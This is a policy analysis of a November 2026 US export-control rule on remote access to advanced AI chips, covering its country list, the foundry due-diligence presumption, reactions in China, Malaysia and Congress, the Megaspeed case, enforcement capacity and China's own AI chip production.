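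The case for including Malaysia is fairly strong. C4ADS traced shipments of restricted chips through the country to Hong Kong and China, and ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s there. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. But the ByteDance and Alibaba arrangements were rentals, not smuggling.

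Megaspeed has its headquarters in Singapore, and prosecutors there brought the $390 million fraud case. Nvidia billed 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore in its financial year to January 2025, though it said less than 2 per cent of its revenue came from goods shipped there. The new licence requirement depends on where the chips are sent, so it does not apply if a Singapore office pays for servers that go straight to Japan. INF Tech arranged to use its Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Thailand had been under suspicion since at least July 2025, when Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted restrictions on AI chips for Malaysia and Thailand because of suspected smuggling.

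However, the list only partly matches the published evidence. It omits India, although C4ADS also traced shipments through there, and Japan, where Tencent has a large rental. Japan may have been left out because it is a close US ally with strict export controls of its own, and the data-centre control covers such rentals anyway. BIS may also have unpublished intelligence.

Brazil's inclusion is the hardest to explain. It is the only Latin American country on the list, and Queiroz notes that BIS neither names a Brazilian company nor gives specific evidence of diversion from Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a data centre meant for ByteDance's TikTok, under construction at the port of Pecém in the north-east.

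That would explain an otherwise odd choice. A Brazilian company could have installed thousands of B200s at the site for TikTok without a licence under § 744.24, because recommender systems are exempt. The five-country requirement has no such exemption, so BIS can now examine the order before the chips ship and set conditions on how ByteDance uses them. This explanation is an inference from how the two controls work together, and BIS has not confirmed it.

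### The presumption about advanced chips

The controls on Malaysia and Brazil cover finished chips, but a Chinese company could also design its own AI chip and order it from a factory in Taiwan or South Korea under someone else's name. A designer usually sends its plans to a foundry, such as TSMC or Samsung, which makes the dies, the bare pieces of silicon. A packager then mounts one or more dies in a protective case, sometimes with memory beside them, and tests the result. Neither the foundry nor the packager can always tell who the chip is really for.

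In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a die that TSMC had made. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei without a licence since 2020. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. CSIS later reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million such dies that ended up with Huawei.

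BIS published the Foundry Due Diligence Rule on 16 January 2025, three months after the discovery, and gave companies only until 31 January to comply. The rule targets the kind of order that Sophgo had placed, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List the same week. BIS, however, presented the rule as a response to public requests for more due-diligence procedures and as a way to help foundries and packagers.

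The rule works by reversing the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a logic chip (a processor rather than memory) with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or anything more advanced, BIS presumes that it is a data-centre AI chip in entry 3A090.a. Foundries have used such technology for about a decade, so the presumption also catches ordinary processors for phones, cars and network equipment. Until November 2026, there were three ways to overcome it:

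- The designer is on BIS's list of approved designers, which includes Nvidia and AMD, or counts as "authorised" under BIS's conditions.
- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager that BIS has approved confirms the transistor count.

BIS uses a transistor count because a foundry can estimate it without understanding the chip's design. The foundry multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors its manufacturing process fits into each square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process typically fits about 90 million, so a die of 300 square millimetres has about 27 billion transistors and passes, while one of 400 has about 36 billion and fails. The H100 has 80 billion. The count is a cruder measure than TPP, but a customer cannot falsify it by misdescribing what the chip does.

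#### What the November 2026 rule removes

BIS has withdrawn both transistor-count routes for many designers. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean electronics newspaper, designers lose these routes if they or their ultimate parents are in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five newly listed countries. Unless these designers get approval or authorisation, the foundry must treat their chips as advanced AI chips, including those made for household appliances such as washing machines.

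One explanation for the change is that it is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia, dividing an AI processor into smaller chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors each, and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. The performance-density measure guards against the same trick, but counting transistors one packaged chip at a time does not. BIS says it wants "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

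But the change also affects many chips that have nothing to do with AI data centres. 이 reports that small and medium-sized designers without approved status were the main users of the two routes. A Singaporean company that designs a network chip with 9 billion transistors could previously rely on its packager's count. Now it must seek BIS's approval, or its foundry needs a licence to deliver the chips. Foundries and packagers may lose orders as a result. Six of the 24 packagers that BIS has approved worldwide are Korean, including Samsung.

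The consequences for Chinese designers could be larger still. TSMC makes Xiaomi's XRING O1, a 2025 phone processor with 19 billion transistors, which was comfortably under the limit. If 이's account is right, TSMC can no longer use the transistor count to show that such a chip is harmless, and BIS seems unlikely to approve many Chinese designers. These companies would have to wait for licences, buy processors from foreign designers such as Qualcomm, or move their orders to Chinese foundries, whose best technology is some way behind TSMC's. The presumption was meant to keep AI chips from Huawei, but this version could bring new customers to the foundries that Huawei depends on.

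### What repealing the Diffusion Rule changes

The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule matters even though BIS never enforced it. The rule was still in the regulations, and a later administration could have withdrawn the promise not to enforce it. Some of its provisions were not due to apply until 15 January 2026, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

From the main compliance date in May 2025, exporters formally needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Switzerland or Malaysia, but in practice they could ship without one. The November 2026 rule abolishes the requirement for Switzerland and introduces one for Malaysia that applies in practice. The table compares the two systems for buyers with no American or Chinese parent company.

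| Destination | Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Few limits | No licence for the destination |
| India and Switzerland | Licence, with a national cap | No licence for the destination |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence, with a national cap | Licence, as before 2025 |
| The five listed countries | Licence, with a national cap | Licence, with no cap |

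The end of the caps matters most in the countries where Chinese companies rent on a large scale. Malaysia's basic quota of 790 million TPP came to about 21,900 B200s, fewer than the 36,000 that ByteDance alone planned to use there. BIS could now license all 36,000. The new system gives officials more discretion and makes it harder for buyers to predict what they will be allowed to buy.

BIS also removed entry 4E091, the control on model weights, and has not replaced it. Few models had reached the entry's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in January 2025, but the leading American developers have probably trained models above it since, so BIS is giving up control over more models than if it had repealed the entry promptly.

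According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two important parts of the Diffusion Rule. One is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The new licences depend on this scope because, under the 2024 text, BIS would have required licences for Malaysia but lost jurisdiction over many of the chips that Malaysian companies import from Taiwan.

The other is a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies move chips between countries for development, production and storage without a separate licence for each shipment. Factories in Malaysia package chips and assemble servers for customers worldwide. The exception should keep the new requirement from delaying chips that are only passing through these factories.

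### Threats against countries that tolerate evasion

BIS also warns governments that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It says these countries could face restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements for advanced chips, or a lower status in the US export-control system. The people and companies involved could be added to the Entity List or temporarily banned from receiving US goods.

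Under the EAR, a country's group helps determine whether it can receive many kinds of goods without a licence, so moving Thailand into a stricter group could delay shipments of aircraft parts or laboratory equipment as well as chips. Import restrictions would probably be the most painful measure for countries that sell large amounts of electronics to the United States, but BIS cannot impose them by amending its export rules. The administration would need another legal basis, such as Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

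It is unclear what a government must do to avoid these measures. Singapore, for example, has brought a fraud case over Nvidia servers but does not enforce US export controls as such. Washington could see that as cooperation or as tolerance of violations, depending on what else it wanted from Singapore. The vagueness may be deliberate, since it gives every listed government a reason to do more than its own law requires.

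Acting against individual companies is easier, and BIS has done it for years. But a company on the Entity List can sometimes order through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, then suspended it that November for a year. A week before releasing the remote-access rule, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

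## Reactions and enforcement since 16 November 2026

BIS released the rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, and it came into force on 19 November, the day he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Just before hosting him, Beijing had to decide how strongly to object.

### China's threat of countermeasures

Two Chinese ministries responded on 17 November. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The second phrase is Beijing's usual term for US law that reaches conduct abroad. The commerce ministry's statement matters more because that ministry runs China's own export controls. It accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and of departing from what Trump and Xi had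 agreed. It asked for talks and said China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way", according to the state-run Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

The ministry named no measure and set no deadline, so Beijing could hold back without withdrawing the threat. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire later in November, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Beijing could have responded to the rule simply by letting the suspension lapse, but the response would have been ambiguous because China had set the end date before US officials started work on the rule. On 20 November, the day after the talks, China Money Network still described Beijing as showing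 restraint.

The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction describes the rule accurately, since a Japanese cloud company with a large Chinese customer now needs Washington's permission even if no American company takes part in the deal. The US government responds that the chips depend on US technology and that the rule only brings renting into line with existing limits on shipments. China announced a similar rule in October 2025, which would have required a Chinese licence for some foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, but suspended it under the trade truce.

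It is harder to judge whether the rule broke an agreement between the two presidents. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the results of their earlier meetings that year: new bodies for trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. None of these is a promise not to restrict remote access, though the ministry may have meant a general understanding that neither side would add restrictions.

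### The talks in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent and Rubio sat beside Trump, and China Money Network notes that their agencies had helped draft the rule.

Trump told Fox News afterwards that he and Xi had discussed AI throughout dinner that evening. In a Reuters account of the interview, relayed in *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok* (Diniar, 2026), Trump said he did not want to tell companies like Nvidia that they could make chips but not sell them. He said that in two or three years, if he was still in office, he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China, because the company would have something newer by then. His term ends in January 2029, about two months after the earlier date and before the later one. The remark still matters for the rule because INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance arranged to rent Blackwell chips, and there would be much less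 reason to stop Chinese companies renting chips they could buy.

These remarks are about sales, and it is unconfirmed whether the two men discussed the remote-access rule itself. There is better evidence that Trump did not trade the rule away. It came into force on schedule, and PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that "the remote access has been curtailed". In early December, Malaysia's government was still working out how to enforce the rule. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the leaders' three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin produced no new agreement on advanced technology either.

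Bessent was a little early, because data centres that already served large Chinese customers have until 17 February to get a licence. That deadline also leaves time for the US and China to reach a deal. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, the truce ends on 10 January, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January. Washington could make a deal without amending the rule, since case-by-case review lets BIS approve more applications when relations are good and fewer when they are not.

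Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing should "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team before the Miami summit. But Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thinks the summit will not change America's decision to compete with China, and that Jensen Huang's downfall could make the technology dispute worse.

### Who wrote the rule

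Garcia Herrero also said that officials in Beijing see divisions inside the Trump administration as a cause of the new controls. BIS encouraged that view in its press release by attributing the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. According to Stan, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, said of the rule, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

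Commerce writes export controls, but the State, Defense and Energy departments normally comment on BIS's drafts and review licence applications. The Treasury usually has a smaller role than those three, though it has experience in working out who really owns a company, because it administers financial sanctions and leads the screening of foreign investment.

The most likely explanation is the quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick. In the week before the release, Bessent publicly said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension on 16 November and suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). He also said, "I understand both sides of it," so he probably did not side firmly with Bessent.

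The wording probably makes little legal difference, because BIS issued the rule under its own powers. It may matter more in practice, because BIS must now interpret a threshold and a definition of "linked data centers" that, by its own account, others drafted. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) notes that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. According to Caputo and Curi's sources, Lutnick warned that tougher action would start a trade war. The Treasury normally has no vote on individual licences, so if Bessent wants strict decisions, he will have to rely on the departments that vote, or on Trump.

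### Congress

The rule's supporters in Congress want more controls as well. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called it "an important step" against loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). He also said in the statement that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China. That overstates what BIS did, since a data centre can still rent 333 B200s to Chinese companies without a licence.

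Others think the administration is guarding one door while holding another open. On the day of the Shenzhen talks, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the figures on H200 and MI325X licences, which covered 21 applications. Counting every approved chip at the H200's TPP, which slightly understates the MI325X:

879,868 × 15,832 ≈ 13.9 billion TPP

13.9 billion ÷ 12 million ≈ 1,160

BIS had thus approved the sale of about 1,160 times as much computing power as it now lets one data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. PBS News points out that approvals are not completed sales, and very few of these chips have reached mainland China. BIS replied to the committee that it had always been open with Congress about its approvals and rejections, and Nvidia replied that its "limited shipments" were legal and authorised. Bessent answered that older chips need no further limits.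 Treating older chips differently is defensible if the aim is to keep China a generation behind, but hard to justify if the worry is the total computing power available to companies with military ties.

Several bills in the Senate would go further, ABC News reports. One would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Another would have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and a third would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that lawmakers were also trying to attach several export-control measures to the annual defence bill. That bill is a promising route because Congress passes one every year, whereas the Remote Access Security Act was still in a Senate committee months after the House passed it almost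 unanimously.

The midterm elections may add to the pressure. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, told China Money Network that Democrats were signalling that they would push hard for strict controls on high-end chips once the new Congress takes office in January. Calls for tighter limits also grew after the resignation of Huang, the industry's best-known critic of such controls, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

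### Malaysia

Most complaints that the rule is too broad come from countries on the new licence list. Malaysia, which has the largest data-centre boom to protect, developed its position over two weeks.

On 18 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply. He said the rule would give investors "clear direction", but he wanted Washington to explain how the licences would work and what operators could still do for third parties, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Malaysian companies were also unsure about the rule. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for guidance and support with the licences. A local operator building its first data centre may never have dealt with BIS, whereas large cloud companies employ export lawyers.

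Johari said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules. If any had, he wanted names and shipping documents, because "we cannot simply accuse". The next day his ministry said it would examine chip shipments with help from customs and other enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

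By 1 December, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had told parliament that Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies, but not conditions that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told Trump the same at a summit of South-East Asian leaders in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

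Anwar said that, under those conditions, American companies could export the chips they produce in Malaysia only to the United States. BIS and the law firms describe no such condition in the November 2026 rule. The rule controls advanced chips that arrive in Malaysia or are transferred there, and American companies are the ones that can receive them without a licence. Anwar may have been describing a demand from wider trade negotiations, since he referred to "existing agreements". His refusal also does not affect the central part of the rule. A Chinese company can build a factory in Malaysia without breaking the rule, but it cannot rent 5,000 B200s there unless someone obtains a licence.

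Anwar said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, and mentioned a $15 billion Google project. His government can argue with Washington about Chinese investment, but it is unlikely to tell operators to ignore BIS.

### Data centres and their investors

On 17 November, before any operator had to react, shares in Malaysian companies linked to data centres fell sharply, and MN Holdings, an engineering contractor, lost as much as 19.35 per cent during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), which relays a report in The Edge Malaysia. Contractors are paid to build data centres, whoever later rents the chips, so the fall suggests that investors expected fewer to be built. However, the 19.35 per cent loss was the low point of one day's trading and is a poor guide to the long-term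 cost.

A week later, Mustaffa said investors and lenders were reassessing the risks in Johor and across the sector. The rule cannot be the whole reason, because about half of financing deals were already on hold before BIS released it, though some lenders may have expected it.

Existing contracts should take longer to change. An operator with a large Chinese customer has no reason to cut it off in November if it can collect rent until February and apply for a licence in the meantime. New projects are more exposed, because a bank making a fifteen-year loan will want to know who may use the building in the second year. Wen notes that South-East Asia's land and electricity attracted both American and Chinese technology companies. In principle, a developer can therefore replace a Chinese customer with an American one. A site planned for ByteDance might work well for Microsoft, though Microsoft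 could then bargain over the price.

### The Megaspeed case

Bessent accused Commerce of acting too late on Megaspeed, and the case is the best available test of how quickly the US government can act. The Commerce and Justice departments responded on 16 November with a joint statement setting out what investigators had done. The table combines the departments' dates, as ABC News reports them, with later events.

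| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation into Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to the company |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US agents and Singaporean officers inspect the company and interview Alice Huang |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| May to November 2026 | Trump approves action against suspected diverters three times, according to Caputo and Curi's sources |
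| November 2026 | The US government blacklists Megaspeed and six affiliates |

The departments say in their defence that they had been working on the case for two years, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before the public row. That is a fair reply to the charge that nobody acted, but a less convincing one to the charge of delay, because a company can be blacklisted without a criminal conviction, and Trump himself said Lutnick may have waited for diplomatic reasons.

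If the joint statement is right, Nvidia had already been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for about four months when it publicly defended the company in October 2025. It may have stopped sales as a precaution during the investigation, but its public defence gave a different impression. Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it takes its obligations under US law extremely seriously, according to the Reuters story on AsiaOne.

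Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated the company over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. Malaysian authorities told all 117 approved data-centre projects not to host the seven blacklisted companies, lease capacity to them or do business with them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). This is stricter in one respect than the US blacklisting, which mainly restricts the supply of goods and so may not cover a landlord who only rents out floor space. One of the seven, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, so Alibaba could lose that capacity well before the February deadline.

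### Who has the records

Malaysia's instruction works because it names seven companies, but identifying the next company like Megaspeed is harder. Johari told parliament on 1 December that his officials could not enforce the US controls "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and that he had asked Washington for a list.

It is hard to track where the chips go. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to send advanced US AI chips out of the country, but permit records don't cover smugglers, who don't apply. Customs codes generally group AI servers with other computers. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so even its own sales records may not show which building a chip ended up in.

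The rule should gradually give BIS much of the list that Johari wants. BIS will receive licence applications for chips sent to Malaysian and other non-American companies in Malaysia, and regular reports on chips sent to American companies there. US law lets the Commerce Department disclose confidential licensing information if it decides that doing so is in the national interest, so it could share names with the Malaysian government. But the applications and reports will not cover chips that arrived before 19 November, including most of those that investigators are worried about now.

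Tracking the chips, as one of the Senate bills proposes, would help with some of these problems. A common proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance from the server. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds is therefore at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed software for checking a chip's location, but the software is optional and smugglers are unlikely to install it.

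This test would have been useful against the "phantom" data centres that allegedly supplied DeepSeek, because an inspector could repeat it every day after the first visit. It would not help against renting, because a chip in Johor that trains a model for ByteDance is where its owner said it would be. To enforce the new control, investigators need contracts, payment records and evidence of who owns the customer, and in most cases they will need help from the operator or the local police to get them.

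### BIS's staff and penalties

BIS is small for this work. In the 2024 fiscal year it had a budget of $191 million and fewer than 600 staff, who also handle exports to Russia, machine tools, aircraft parts and much else. Megaspeed alone imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware in four years. BIS posts a few export control officers abroad to inspect buyers, and in 2024 just one of them covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. That officer could not have visited 117 Malaysian projects in a year while also covering the neighbouring countries. Congress has since given the bureau more money.

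Licensing shifts some of the work to companies, which must describe their customers before the chips ship. This helps BIS, a small agency, but its staff must still read the applications, and each country added to the list brings more of them. If BIS takes many months to review every application from a university that wants eight H100s, it will have less time for data centre operators with tenants it cannot identify.

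The penalties are large enough to matter. In civil cases BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction. For 1,000 B200s at $35,000 each, the maximum would be $70 million, or about four years of rent on those chips at $2 per chip-hour. In 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for supplying Huawei, and in 2025 the design-software company Cadence pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

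Neither case involved AI chips, and both companies had large businesses in the United States that the government could reach. A data-centre operator in Kuala Lumpur may have no American assets to seize, which would leave BIS with the blacklist and the threat to cut off future chips. Both cases also took years. Seagate shipped its drives in 2020 and 2021, and some of Cadence's sales dated from 2015. Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips roughly every two years, and a training run lasts a few months. If BIS moved at the same pace as in those cases, a Chinese company could finish its model and switch to newer chips before BIS punished the operator that rented out the old ones.

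## China's own AI chips, 2022 to 2026

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent enough Nvidia chips can turn to Chinese ones. The largest Chinese supplier is Huawei. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. But the 2026 chips will together have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of those Nvidia ships that year. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and much of the HBM it has used so far came from abroad.

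### The policy and the money

China's policy of self-reliance, or replacing foreign technology with its own, began long before the US controls of 2022. In 2014 the government set up a national chip investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. In 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan set targets for replacing foreign components. In 2019, the year Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, the government added a second fund of about 204 billion yuan.

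In May 2024 the government launched a third fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), as much as the first two together. A separate fund of about 60 billion yuan for AI companies followed in January 2025. Some local governments also subsidise electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips, which need more power for the same work.

The policy has greatly increased China's output of ordinary chips. The country's larger manufacturers made 108.72 billion chips in 2015 and 484.28 billion in 2025 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). But a washing machine's controller and an AI processor each count as one chip in these totals, so they can't be used to judge China's output of AI chips.

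### Design

China has many AI chip designers. Huawei's Ascend series leads, followed by chips from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon, Hygon and several start-ups. According to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026), manufacturing capacity is a more immediate constraint than design skill.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, supports that view. It joins two dies and has a TPP of about 12,000, three-quarters of the H100's. Each die has a TPP of about 6,000, a fifth more than Nvidia's A100, although the Huawei die is smaller and is made with similar technology.

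### Wafers without extreme-ultraviolet machines

Factories make dies on round silicon wafers, printing the circuits with light. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has to use older machines that print with 193-nanometre light and need several passes for a fine layer. Each pass takes time and may be slightly misaligned.

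SMIC has got further with this method than many people expected. N+3, its best process in mass production, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, its newest generation, fits about 224 million. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 found that SMIC's density had improved but a significant efficiency gap remained (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead in density until at least 2030, because China is unlikely to have its own EUV machines before then.

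SMIC's capacity for advanced wafers is less certain. SemiAnalysis estimated it at 45,000 a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need only a small part of that. A wafer holds about 140 dies of the size used in Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950. If 35 per cent of the dies work and each chip needs two, 1.5 million chips a year would take about 5,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis therefore forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips.

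That is hard to reconcile with Liang and Li's account of 15 designers competing for scarce capacity. Phone processors use some of the wafers, and SMIC may serve Huawei first, but the shortage also suggests that SMIC's real capacity, or the share of its dies that work, is lower than these figures imply. SMIC's accounts don't settle the matter. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that its factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but most of them make older kinds of chip. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports unexpectedly strong demand for "AI-related" chips, but the examples given are power-management, memory and controller chips, not AI processors.

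Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that turning a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip takes about eight months, compared with about three months for similar technology at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. If Huawei had ordered extra wafers on the day BIS released the November 2026 rule, it would have received the chips around July 2027. Huawei is building its own factories, which could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines.

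### How many dies work

A speck of dust or a misprint can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a phone processor of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 per cent. If defects are spread evenly, the yield for a die of any other size is:

yield = 0.70^(area ÷ 137)

| Die | Area | Yield at the same defect rate |
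|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% |
| Ascend 950 (each of two) | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (each of two) | about 665 mm² | 18% |
| Largest practical die | about 800 mm² | 12% |

SMIC does not publish its yields, and designers can still use some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, so the true yields may be higher. The calculation still helps explain why Huawei made the 950's dies so much smaller. As a result, the 950 has a TPP of 8,000, a third less than that of the chip it replaces.

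Huawei could use larger dies in the 910C because TSMC had made many of them. TSMC had unlawfully supplied nearly three million Ascend dies by 2024, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. That would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs. McGuire suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in Huawei's earlier chips. If so, the 950 would be the first real test of whether China can mass-produce AI processors.

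### Memory

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the US restricted sales in December 2024. Each Huawei Ascend 910C chip needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for at most about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory, is trying to replace these imports. By August 2026 it was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in the H200, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Two months later it was planning to begin regular production with yields of only 20 to 30 per cent (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). Manufacturers do not normally start production when at least 70 per cent of the output fails, so the decision is good evidence that China is short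 of memory.

Huawei has partly avoided the problem by designing two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR appears to use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory, similar to that in phones. It handles reading the user's input, which takes a lot of arithmetic but needs less memory speed than producing the reply. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at producing the reply. The table shows how Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach 1.5 million chips in 2026. An "H100 equivalent" is the computing power of one H100, so a 950 counts as about half of one.

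| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

More than 40 per cent of the computing power therefore depends on foreign HBM. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate, because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls them highly speculative.

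CXMT would have to expand quickly to fill the gap. SemiAnalysis expects it to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. That calculation excludes chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's output in 2026, so it is a low estimate of what China could make without imports.

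### Packaging

In an AI chip, the processor dies and the HBM sit on an interposer, a piece of silicon with thousands of very fine connections. Sources disagree about how well Chinese packagers can assemble such chips. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes China's access to advanced packaging as severely constrained, while Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength. Chinese companies such as JCET have packaged ordinary chips for decades but have less experience with large interposers. There are no public figures for China's output of advanced packages. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of Ascend packages work.

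Packaging will matter more in the next few years. Huawei plans to quadruple the speed of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20 per cent. Most of the gain must therefore come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and a package that fails wastes the good dies and memory inside it.

Huawei also plans to stack processor dies vertically, a method it calls LogicFolding. US export controls do not cover most of the machines that join the layers. But Huawei will use the method only in phone chips at first and does not expect to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030, about two years after Nvidia is due to stack its own dies.

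### Software

Developers write most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature, so Huawei's chips spend more time waiting for data or instructions. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's 910C achieved about 60 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, although its total processing performance (TPP) rating is 76 per cent of the H100's.

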